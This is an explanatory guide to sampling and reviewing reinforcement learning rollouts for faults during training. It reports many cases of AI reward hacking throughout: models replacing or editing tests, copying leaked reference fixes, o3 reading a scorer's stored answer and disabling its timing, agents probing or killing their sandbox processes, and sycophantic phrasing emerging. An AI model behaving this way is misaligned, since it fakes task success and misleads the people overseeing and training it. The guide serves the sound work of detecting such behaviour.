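# Reading reinforcement learning rollouts: how researchers sample, search and review agent transcripts during training

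## What rollouts are and why researchers read them

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader (a program or a second model) gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. Developers use it after a model has learned to write by imitating text, mostly to improve skills such as programming, mathematics and web research. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final reward. A transcript is the readable record of a rollout. It includes the prompt, the model's reasoning and messages, each tool call and its result, and the grading.

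The weight update uses only the text and the reward, and no one has to look at either. Researchers read transcripts anyway because very different attempts can earn the same reward.

### The training loop

Each task belongs to an environment, a family of tasks that share tools, files and rules. A coding environment, for instance, might have a set of repositories with known bugs, a command line for the model to work in, and tests that check the repair. At each training step, the software draws a batch of prompts from the environments, and the model makes a group of several rollouts for each prompt. The rollouts in a group differ, sometimes a great deal, because the model samples its words partly at random.

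The grader scores each one, and the software then compares rewards within the group. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a model to play the board game Diplomacy, give the rule in a simple form. For a group of K rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is its own reward minus the group's mean:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K

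A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Many implementations also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign. The next step then starts with the slightly changed model.

In a hypothetical group of four rollouts, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

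| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model repaired the bug | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | The model edited the test so that it always passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | The model made a wrong repair | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | The model repaired the bug, but the test server timed out | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The update reinforces B's tampering as much as A's repair, and it discourages D's sound work as much as C's mistake. The two right-hand columns don't distinguish A from B or C from D, but a researcher could tell them apart by reading a few lines of the transcripts.

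By the same arithmetic, if all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, describes this happening on questions that the model reliably gets right or reliably gets wrong. A task that no rollout can pass therefore mostly wastes computing time, but a task that breaks for only some rollouts does more harm, because it produces differences in reward unrelated to the quality of the work.

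### How quickly rollouts accumulate

Even a small research project produces more transcripts than its members could read. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Their coding runs lasted 400 steps, so each run produced 102,400 rollouts (16 × 16 × 400). They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data. That makes 1,024,000 rollouts for one experimental condition, and the paper compares many.

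Those rollouts are short because the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Yan and colleagues had fewer but longer rollouts. Their two runs of 25 steps, with 8 groups per step and 16 rollouts per group, produced 6,400 Diplomacy games. Each game was about 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of about 320 million tokens of negotiation and moves.

Commercial runs are orders of magnitude larger. The company Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of training, or roughly forty every second (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and around 2% took more than an hour.

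### What a reward curve cannot show

Researchers usually track a run by plotting mean reward against training step. In Wong and colleagues' set-up, each point averages the rewards of 256 rollouts. It can be a mistake to read a rising line as progress or a flat one as difficulty, though people naturally do both.

A rise in reward may mean that the model is learning the task, or that it has found a reward hack, a way to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader against the task's intent. Wong and colleagues built their coding environment so that both can earn the same reward. They mention in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer contains its own function of that name, it replaces the real tests. A correct solution earns 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a wrong solution with a replaced test function can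 earn the same 3.5. On the standard problem set, every run without a countermeasure ended in hacking, which under their main definition means that exploits outnumbered correct answers.

The reward curve can mislead even when the model does nothing devious, because some graders are lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 2.3% of sampled rewarded rollouts in Open-SWE-Traces, a dataset from NVIDIA, are wrong fixes, which would count as successes in a training run. The figure is rough because it appears to rest on nine confirmed cases.

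A second score that training does not optimise catches some of these cases. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five signals, only one of which was the correctness of the answer. At step 1,000 the training score was near 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen to about 19.9%, from about 26.8% at step 500. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar case with medical questions unlike those in training. The score from the training-side grader kept rising to 72%, while an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In the test environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off for two models and dropped for two others when the models began to cheat.

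But a second score shows only that something has gone wrong. Verma's run later collapsed, and its outputs grew much longer. He suspected that a length limit was cutting answers off, so he doubled it, but the run collapsed again. The cause was the reward, which gave the agent credit for appearing to search carefully whether or not its answer was right. Separate records of what the agent did (how often it searched, whether its answer matched what it found) were more useful for diagnosing the problem than either score.

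Flat curves are ambiguous too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists four possible explanations for a group with no successes: the task was hard, the requirements were unclear, the environment was broken, or the grading had failed. To tell these apart, the team used judges, which are language models that read a transcript and answer a set question about it. Verma's agent was failing questions that need two or three searches in a row because it ran out of permitted turns, but he had been blaming the model. When he raised the cap to four turns, accuracy on those questions rose by about 15 percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from further training in the same run.

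A missing tool can flatten a curve in the same way, or raise it. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes some synthetic tasks that required image understanding through an unavailable service. The model could then earn reward by inventing plausible answers.

### What readers look for

Researchers who read rollouts are mostly looking for broken tasks, faulty graders, reward hacks, and unexpected behaviour that earns no reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public inventory of such findings in *Avalon-M1*. They trained teams of agents in 147 environments and used the rollouts to audit those environments during training. Although they had checked the environments before launch, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

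Broken tasks are the most obvious faults that researchers find by reading rollouts. Some problems in R2E-Gym, a public collection, had empty statements. Zarov and colleagues count 34 environments with misgraded or broken tasks, and 49 in which a failure such as a memory limit or a stalled server ended the session. These figures count environments with at least one fix, not the number of rollouts each fault spoiled.

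Errors from faulty graders are harder to notice. Zarov and colleagues note that a lost session can be retried or dropped, but a false zero returned as a grade is treated in training as a real outcome. Rollout D in the table is an example. They add that such zeros correlate with behaviour. For example, if long, careful solutions time out more often than short ones, the model learns to avoid the long, careful ones.

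Reward hacks have the longest literature. Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking among the concrete problems of AI safety in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their definition, a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. This definition applies to reward functions, but someone reading a transcript needs a test for a single rollout, and papers differ on what counts as a hack. *Occamy-1.0* excludes ordinary errors and unfinished work unless the model uses them to influence the evaluation. Wong and colleagues use a broader definition that includes a biography padded with invented facts, because it scores well on detail at the expense of truth. Two reviews of the same run could report quite different numbers of hacks solely because they define the term differently.

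Some hacks are obvious once someone looks. Zarov and colleagues asked agents to write a Redis server (a kind of database) from scratch in Rust, and one submission was a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. Other hacks could also be called defects in the scoring, and either way the fix is to change the scoring. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. Leaving a hack in place may do more harm than wasting a run, since Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that hacks learned in production coding environments generalise to broader misalignment, including sabotage.

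Unexpected behaviour without reward is the easiest of the four to miss, because it doesn't show up in the score. In 25 environments, Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform they were running on, for instance by trying to kill the process that executed their commands or by moving system libraries. In one security exercise this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Such probes ended the agent's own session, so anyone who read only the high-scoring rollouts would have seen few of them. In a milder example, Yan and colleagues rewarded Diplomacy agents for territory and, slightly, for sending messages, yet the traits that helped to tell early rollouts from late ones included a Napoleonic persona with royal titles and switches into foreign languages in mid-conversation. In a medical chat environment, Wong and colleagues saw "You're absolutely right" become more common, although no part of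 the reward asked for the phrase.

One explanation is that popular training methods apply a single advantage to every token of a rollout. When a rollout scores well, they reinforce everything else the model did as strongly as the part that earned the score.

### Training rollouts and evaluation transcripts

Much of the published tooling for reading rollouts was built to read transcripts of evaluations, in which a finished model takes a fixed set of tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide with contributors from the British and American government AI institutes, defines log analysis as turning unstructured records into structured data that can be used to answer questions about a system or its test set-up. The guide uses Inspect Scout, an open-source program that runs "scanners", each of which takes some part of a transcript and returns a readable result. The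 UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners that look for refusals, signs that a model is aware of being tested, and attempts to call tools that do not exist.

Much of this also applies to training. A call to an unavailable tool means about the same thing in training as in a test. The institute's advice to read some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, and then to check the scanner's results against human labels, applies to both.

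Training can produce far more rollouts than an evaluation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an evaluation audit of 712 trials, with 8 attempts at each of 89 tasks. A judge could review the full record of each attempt, and it flagged 24 of the 500 passes as reward hacking. Inspect Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, which suits an audit of that size, but a training run the size of Beam's produces 712 rollouts in under twenty seconds.

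The model changes at every step of training, and so does the behaviour a reader is looking for, whereas in an evaluation the model stays the same. *SearchArt* (2026), which covers the training of a search agent, concludes that fixed rules cannot practically list every hacking pattern, because behaviour evolves during a run and differs between experimental configurations. Reading the starting model's transcripts thoroughly does not settle much either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking becomes dominant, and that the onset varies substantially even between repeated runs of one recipe. A scanner checked on early rollouts may therefore need checking again later. Even a single rollout can come from more than one version of the model. Reflection AI, for example, updated the weights while long rollouts were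 still in progress.

Evaluations often repeat a task, as *K2-Horizon* does, but training repeats tasks far more. Wong and colleagues use a set of 992 coding problems, so over 400 steps each problem comes up six or seven times and produces about a hundred rollouts from different stages of the model's development. Readers can compare a success with a failure on the same prompt, but the repetition complicates counting because findings cluster by task. An audit in *Occamy-1.0* confirmed four hacks among 4,352 trajectories, all from repeated attempts at one task, so they count as four hacked rollouts but only one hacked task.

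Finally, mistakes are harder to undo in training. When the judge in *K2-Horizon* flagged those 24 passes, the team could rescore them as failures and correct the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. Rescoring can't undo a training step, because the bad reward has already changed the weights and the next rollouts come from the altered model. Zarov and colleagues ran an audit round every one to three days while training continued, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions.

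## Recording rollouts and choosing which ones to read

An audit like the one Zarov and colleagues ran requires saved rollouts. Rollouts aren't needed for training after the weights have been updated, and some set-ups discard most of the text. A reviewer can't recreate a lost rollout by running the prompt again, because the model has since changed and its sampling is partly random. Reviewers can therefore read only what the team decided, before the run began, to write to disk.

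### What to save

A rollout record should mainly contain the full text. NVIDIA's *Rollout Collection*, a guide to the company's NeMo Gym software for training environments, lists the input, the model's reasoning and tool calls, the final output and a verification score. The record should also include the results of the tool calls, since some hacks show up nowhere else. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-Gym, a public set of coding tasks, exposed the official fix through the project's version history, and that another coding environment had left reference solutions on a side branch inside the sandbox. An agent that copies such a fix may submit exactly the code an honest agent would have written, so the evidence of copying is in the command it ran and the text the command returned.

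Shortened logs lose this evidence. The training library retrain writes a file of completions for qualitative analysis, but according to retrain's *Logging & wandb*, each entry holds only the first 200 characters of the prompt and the first 500 of the completion, about a hundred words. That might be enough for short answers, but it would barely cover the opening of one of Yan and colleagues' 50,000-token Diplomacy games.

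Rewards need to be recorded by component as well as in total. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a judge to which they had added a known bias, such as scoring answers higher for praising themselves. The training reward was the ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the biased feature appeared, so a total of 0.9 could mean a good answer or an answer worth 0.4 plus self-praise. Because the researchers recorded both the ordinary score and the total, they could plot the gap between them and see when hacking began. A reward that is a weighted sum, like Verma's five signals, can also be split into components, but most real graders don't split so neatly.

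The grader's output, such as test results or a judge's explanation, shows why a rollout got its score. Saving the inputs as well lets researchers grade the rollout again. NVIDIA's *reverify rollouts* documents a NeMo Gym command that matches saved inputs to saved rollouts and runs a changed grader over them without starting the model, provided the grader supports it. The guide's example, loosening a rule about boxed answers, is a realistic repair. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a rule-based mathematics grader with a hand audit of 200 responses. The results differed on five, all of them correct answers that the model had failed to put in a box.

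Each rollout also needs labels for the training step, environment, prompt, group, and position within the group. Query tools such as Transluce's *Docent*, which imports NeMo Gym rollouts and accepts database-style queries about them, depend on these labels. The environment's version matters as well as its name, because rollouts from before and after a fix are attempts at different tasks. Zarov and colleagues, for example, modified environments in the middle of the run.

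A log needs to record both the training step that used a rollout and the version of the weights that generated it, because the step alone doesn't identify the weights. Prime Intellect's *Training*, the manual for the open-source library prime-rl, says that by default the oldest weights used to generate any part of a rollout can be up to eight versions behind the weights being trained on it. If the team also saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, a reviewer can generate more rollouts of a suspicious prompt from roughly the same model that produced the original. prime-rl saves no checkpoints by default, and if a user turns them on without setting an interval, it saves only one, at the end of training.

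### What three systems keep by default

Tinker, a training service, writes two kinds of file about the rollouts in each iteration (its word for a training step). According to Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, one is a summary file with one line per rollout, which lists the iteration, group, place in the group, tags, sampling step and rewards, as well as the length and reward of every turn. The other contains the prompts, responses, grading details and reward breakdowns.

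By default, that text file covers only four groups per iteration. It would hold a quarter of the rollouts with the 16 prompts per step that Wong and colleagues used, and an eighth with Lyu and colleagues' 32. A reviewer could see in the summaries that one answer was ten times the usual length but find that its text wasn't saved. The number of groups is configurable and should be much higher for a run that someone plans to audit.

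The saved files may also be missing groups that the software drops because every rollout got the same reward. These include groups from any task so broken that no rollout can pass it. Tinker's accounts list the tokens and cost of dropped groups separately, outside any iteration. The cost figure shows how much sampling went to these groups, but a team should check before the run whether their text will be saved.

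The open-source library verl traces every rollout unless the user sets a limit, according to its *Trace Function Usage Instructions* (2025). A separate setting adds readable text to the stored token numbers. Tracing every rollout can produce dozens of gigabytes a day. The limit applies separately to each worker, one of the parallel processes that generate rollouts. At every step, each worker randomly picks up to a set number of samples (prompts) and records all of their rollouts. Four workers with 5 samples each and 4 rollouts per sample produce 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 traces a step, but these cover only 20 different prompts, which limits what a reviewer can conclude from them. Because the prompts are chosen at random, the traces still represent the whole step, which a fixed choice of prompts might not.

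prime-rl writes trace files for every step to the run's own directory by default, but uploads rollouts to the company's hosted viewer only every tenth step. Someone who works from the viewer sees a tenth of the steps. The library also drops rollouts that exceed the eight-version limit. Long rollouts are more likely to exceed it, so the set that trained the model probably contains fewer long attempts than the model actually made.

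### How many random rollouts it takes to see a behaviour

The simplest way to choose is uniformly at random, with every saved rollout equally likely to be picked. Researchers don't need to guess what might be wrong, so this method doesn't systematically exclude any kind of fault. It can miss rare faults, and the probability of missing them is easy to calculate.

Suppose a behaviour has prevalence p, the share of all rollouts in which it occurs. One random rollout lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

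P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior appears in a fraction p of rollouts, a reader needs a random sample of n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) rollouts, rounded up, to have probability c of seeing it at least once. For c = 95% and small p, n is about 3/p.

| Prevalence | Chance of a case in 100 reads | Chance in 1,000 reads | Reads for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
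| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

A common rule of thumb falls in the first of these columns. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) advises people who evaluate AI products to start with 100 diverse transcripts and to annotate at least the first 30 themselves. That is sensible for finding a product's ordinary failures, which tend to be common, but 100 transcripts are too few to establish that a training run is clean. In a run of 100 million rollouts, the scale given in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a problem with a prevalence of 0.1% affects 100,000 rollouts, yet someone who read 100 rollouts at random would most likely see no affected ones.

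Behaviours can be rarer still before training reinforces them. Lyu and colleagues studied hack-like answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their small base model fell into any of 14 families of such answers. At that rate, about 0.011%, a researcher would need to read about 27,600 random responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Missing them might not have mattered much, because none of the patterns took hold within 300 steps in control runs where the researchers had not planted them beforehand. A much longer run would give the model more chances to produce one.

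The formula assumes that the reader or judge recognises every case in the sample. If they recognise only half, p becomes p/2 and the required number of reads roughly doubles. Measuring how common a behaviour is also takes more reading than detecting it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that reliably measuring the probability of an event near 10^-5 takes on the order of a million samples. That many samples would contain about ten cases, whereas 300,000 would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one.

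### Spreading reads across environments and steps

Random sampling draws rollouts roughly in proportion to the training mix, so researchers read few from environments that make up a small share of it. Stratified sampling fixes this by grouping the rollouts, for example by environment, and drawing a set number from each group.

Sampling from each environment separately can greatly reduce the number of rollouts to read. If a run has 200 environments, and one small environment supplies 0.05% of the rollouts and has a hack in 20% of them, the prevalence across the run is 0.20 × 0.0005 = 0.01%. At that prevalence, the table gives 29,956 random reads for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Within that environment, 14 reads are enough, because 1 − 0.8^14 = 95.6%. The reader doesn't know which environment has the problem, so they must read 14 rollouts from each. That makes 2,800 in total,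 less than a tenth of the number needed when sampling at random across the whole run.

Stratifying saves reading here because the environment supplies only a small share of the rollouts. If all 200 environments supplied equal shares, the same hack would have a prevalence of 0.1%, and detecting it would take 2,995 rollouts with random reading and 2,800 with stratified reading, so stratifying would help very little.

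Stratified sampling that takes the same number of rollouts from each environment can miss rare faults in large environments. Suppose one environment supplies half the data and has a hack in 0.1% of its rollouts. A random sample of 2,800 rollouts has about a 75% chance of including at least one hack from that environment. A stratified sample of the same size, with only 14 rollouts from each environment, has a 1.4% chance. Stratified sampling is still good at finding common faults in small environments, so a review that has to cover both kinds of fault should probably spend part of its budget on each kind of sample.

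Rollouts can also be stratified by training step. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers the training of two language models, describes regular audits throughout the run to catch shortcuts that earlier screening missed. It is hard to predict when a shortcut will appear. In the six runs where Wang and colleagues produced hacking, all with the same base model, the estimated start ranged from step 68 to step 478. An audit of only the first hundred steps would have missed most of these cases, and an audit of only the last hundred would have given little indication of when the hacking began.

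Dividing by both environment and step can require too many reads. Ten phases of training and 200 environments make 2,000 cells, and reading 14 rollouts in each would take 28,000 reads, almost as many as the random sample that stratifying was meant to replace. With 2,800 reads, each cell would get only one or two. Good coverage across steps also doesn't help if the reader considers each rollout in isolation. Wang and colleagues tested automatic monitors that read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and these raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The researchers explain that a stylistic shortcut looks harmless in a single answer and becomes visible only when someone compares early rollouts with late ones.

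### Choosing by reward

The rollouts with the highest reward are the best place to look for hacks that score higher than honest solutions. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports an example from a neighbouring field, in which a language model proposes programs and a scorer ranks them. On a cloud-scheduling task, the best honest programs scored about 0.01, while programs that found the evaluation code and used it to try out candidates typically scored above 0.015. The researchers discovered these hacks by manual inspection and then filtered out everything above 0.015.

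A surprisingly high score can have causes other than reward hacking. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents, describes an audit of suspicious high-reward rollouts that separates real hacks from judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive scoring rubrics. All of these are worth fixing, so reading the rollouts is useful even when it turns up no hack.

Ranking rollouts by reward works badly when the reward is only 0 or 1, because every pass ties for first place and reading the top-ranked rollouts amounts to reading a random selection of passes. When environments use different reward scales, a ranking across the whole run will fill up with rollouts from the environment with the largest rewards, so it makes more sense to rank within each environment. Even within one environment, a hack can earn a middling score, as the program that printed "error" for every input did in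 Zarov and colleagues' WebAssembly environment.

Someone who reads only high-reward rollouts will miss the failures, including every rollout of a task that always scores zero. Zarov and colleagues found that a public collection called TMax-15K lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed. If a missing program makes a task impossible to pass, all of that task's rollouts will be among the lowest-scoring, along with correct work that was wrongly scored zero.

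Reviewing only passing attempts also misses failed attempts to cheat. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports a check of all 2,300 passing attempts in a set of agent tests. A judge labelled 17 of them as reward hacking. The check excluded failed attempts on the grounds that they earn no reward, which was the right choice for finding out whether cheating had inflated the pass rates. Someone reviewing a training run has more reason to care about an agent that tried to edit the tests and failed, because it may learn how within the next few hundred training steps.

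Comparing high- and low-reward rollouts within one group recovers some of this. The rollouts share a prompt, so differences in prompt difficulty can't explain the gap in reward. If the higher-reward attempt did nothing differently, the grader or the infrastructure is at fault. A reader could use this comparison to catch a correct bug fix that lost its reward because a server timed out. *AgentOmnia* compared successful rollouts with zero- and low-reward ones more broadly and found that failed attempts often repeated tool calls until they ran out of room, when the agent could have asked for the missing information.

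Groups with a single success deserve attention first. Where the software divides advantages by the standard deviation, as Lyu and colleagues did with groups of eight, a rewarded rollout has the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that got the reward. A lone success (q = 1/8) gets 2.47, while each success in a group of seven successes (q = 7/8) gets 0.35. The lone success therefore carries seven times the weight. If it was a hack, the model learns the hack quickly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, where an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

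But this comparison only works when a group contains both successes and failures, and some of the worst faults produce groups that don't. An impossible task produces groups of all failures, while a hack that most rollouts use can produce many groups of all successes. If 95% of rollouts exploit a flaw and succeed, about 66% of groups of eight will consist entirely of such rollouts (0.95^8). This kind of review can therefore stop showing a behaviour as it becomes dominant in training. A few all-failure and all-success groups therefore belong in the sample.

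### Outliers and sudden changes

Researchers can easily search for rollouts with unusual lengths, errors or odd rewards because the summaries include this information. RedAI Infra's *Rollout Result Viewer*, for example, can sort a step's rollouts by reward or response length. The analysis system in *SearchArt* focuses on unsuccessful rollouts and on those that ran past the model's length limit without a valid answer. Tool-call counts for these categories showed that the agent persistently searched more than it needed to. According to Prime Intellect's manual, a few failed or empty rollouts are normal, but a sustained rate above 5% is a warning sign.

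A histogram of rewards can show oddities that no single rollout would reveal. In the WebAssembly environment, for example, the many identical scores would appear as a spike, even though the score itself is unremarkable. It is also useful to look for prompts that earn almost nothing for many steps and then suddenly earn a lot. Training repeats its prompts, so these jumps are easy to find if the log identifies each prompt.

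In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) give the main objection to sampling outliers, which is that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. A long rollout, for example, often has nothing else unusual about it. A batch of outliers can also fill up with a single known fault, such as one unreliable server, so that reading more of them teaches the reader nothing new. Because the method selects extremes, it misses any hack of ordinary length with an ordinary score. It also misses a behaviour once most rollouts show it, since the behaviour is then no longer an outlier.

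When a metric changes at a particular point in training, it makes sense to read many rollouts from around that point. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents a run's saved rollouts and asked when the hacking had started. One agent sampled early, middle and late steps and noticed that answers increasingly ended with some version of "feel free to ask". It then measured how often the phrase appeared at a few intermediate steps and read closely around the rise. It answered step 91, which matched the researchers' reference. In an exploratory trial on another run, an agent mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly reported hacking but dated the start to step 631, when the reference was step 116. The researchers think human auditors, too, should not read only the latest high-scoring outputs.

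Dense reading works only when a plotted metric has changed. A fault present from the first step causes no such change, and neither does a behaviour that none of the metrics reflects. The start of a gradual drift is also hard to locate. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, it could be placed anywhere between step 301 and step 443, depending on the thresholds. Because a rollout may come from weights several versions old, the reader should begin somewhat before the step where the curve bends.

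### From a targeted sample to a prevalence estimate

All the targeted methods are useful because they raise the share of interesting rollouts in the sample, but this also means that the raw share is not an estimate of prevalence. In the stratified example, with 14 reads from each of 200 environments, the small environment makes up 0.5% of the sample but only 0.05% of the run. A reader would find the hack in about 0.1% of the rollouts read, ten times its true prevalence.

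The remedy is to weight each rollout by the inverse of its probability of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this every day at Pinterest. A model gives each item a risk score s, and the system draws items with probability proportional to a weight that rises with the score. Their formula also counts how many times users viewed an item. Rollouts have no views, so for them it reduces to

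w = s^γ + ε

where γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky items and ε is a small positive number. Dividing w by the sum of all the weights gives the draw probability p_i. If Y_i is 1 when the rollout in draw i shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated prevalence is

θ = Σ(Y_i / p_i) / Σ(1 / p_i)

The ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, which reweighting requires. If low-reward rollouts had no chance of selection, a researcher can't weight the high-reward ones to represent them. Husain and Shankar's advice to keep some random transcripts in every batch serves much the same purpose, and it also gives the reader a chance of finding problems that the current signals don't describe.

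In a hypothetical audit that illustrates the sampling weights, a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 rollouts as suspicious, and a reviewer reads 200 of the flagged rollouts and 200 of the rest.

| Stratum | Rollouts | Read | Hacks found | Weight of each read | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 200 | 1 | 495 | 495 |

The raw share is 61 out of 400, or 15%. The weighted estimate is 795 out of 100,000, or 0.8%. More than half of that estimate comes from a single rollout, and if the reviewer had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 0.3%. Dobi and colleagues track this instability with an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 204, so for estimating prevalence the 400 reads are worth about as much as 204 equally weighted ones. The classifier made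 examples much easier to find without making the estimated total much more certain.

Correcting for uneven sampling can lower or raise an estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of the add-on instructions and scripts that people write for AI agents, oversampled rare vulnerability types and skills that came with scripts. Weighting lowered the vulnerability rate from 38.7% in the raw sample to 27.3%. In Lyu and colleagues' hand audit of 200 responses, the grader agreed with the human on 97.5%, and weighting each stratum by its size raised the agreement rate to 99.7%.

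Weighting doesn't correct for dependence between rollouts. Attempts at the same prompt share its wording, files, tests and loopholes, so once one attempt has shown a hack, another hacked attempt adds little evidence about the rest of the run. If a sample has m rollouts per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then n reads carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four rollouts per prompt, verl's 80 traces are equivalent to about 32 independent reads when ρ is 0.5, and 20 when rollouts of the same prompt always behave alike (ρ = 1).

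If a hack occurs in every rollout of 1% of prompts, the chance of detecting it depends only on how many prompts are sampled. A sample of 80 rollouts has a 55% chance of including the hack if the rollouts come from 80 prompts, but an 18% chance if they come from 20. Reading one rollout from each of many prompts is therefore better for detecting a behaviour or estimating its frequency, although comparing rewards within a group requires reading several rollouts from that group.

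The evaluation audit in *K2-Horizon* shows how strong this clustering can be. The 24 flagged passes came from 10 of the 89 tasks. A reviewer with time for only 40 attempts who read all eight attempts at five random tasks would have had a 54% chance of missing every flagged pass. Reading one random attempt at each of 40 different tasks would have reduced that chance to below 25%.

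## Reading a rollout by hand

Some sampled transcripts are hundreds of messages long. It works better to start with the task and the grader than with the first message. A reader who starts at the first message and reads down follows the model's own account of the task and can easily come to share its mistakes.

### An order for reading

The first things to read are the task prompt, exactly as the model received it, and the grader's code or instructions. Together they show where the grader would pass wrong answers or fail right ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. One task asks for the colour of a line in a plot, and the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue". A reader who doesn't know this in advance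 might spend a long time looking for the agent's error when the answer was misgraded.

Next, the reader writes down in a line or two which files a good solution would change, which commands it would need, and roughly what it would score. This makes odd results easier to notice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. A reader who had noted a plausible running time beforehand would have been suspicious, even without following the code.

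The reader then checks the final answer and the reward, preferably grading the answer before looking at the recorded reward so that the reward can't influence the grade. Any difference between the grade and the reward is itself a finding.

The reader only now goes back through the actions to find the step that decided the outcome. Mohl and colleagues print part of a transcript from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a bug in the web framework Django. At message 69 the agent opened an entry in the project's history that contained the official fix, and at message 86 it wrote the same patch, including the explanatory comment. Message 69 matters most for judging this rollout, because the final patch looks like good work.

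*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, and notes that about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more helpful than the whole transcript. Tool results deserve as much attention as the model's messages. According to the guide, error messages in AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

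### Notes first, categories later

For each rollout, the reader writes a short free-text note recording what happened, at which message, and what was surprising. A note on one of Mohl and colleagues' CORE-Bench transcripts might read: "Passed, but never ran the analysis. Read the labels off the plotting script (message 16)." The message number lets a second reader check the claim.

A note should claim only what the transcript supports. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on problems with checkable answers, warns against inferring a particular error in the process from a wrong final answer alone, or treating missing evidence as proof that a behaviour was absent. If the log doesn't show the agent testing its code, for instance, the reader should check that the log is complete before concluding that the agent ran no tests.

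The reader groups rollouts into categories after a first batch, perhaps the thirty or so transcripts that Husain and Shankar suggest annotating personally. A reader who starts with a ready-made list tends to file each rollout under the nearest heading, and behaviour that nobody expected ends up under "other". In *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, an undated and openly opinionated guide, the practitioner Auriel advises logging anything new straight away and classifying it later. The first headings will be rough, and some will need splitting, which means going back to the earlier notes.

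A common rule is to stop reading when new rollouts no longer yield new categories, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. This is reasonable for common faults, since more reading would mostly turn up further examples of faults already found.

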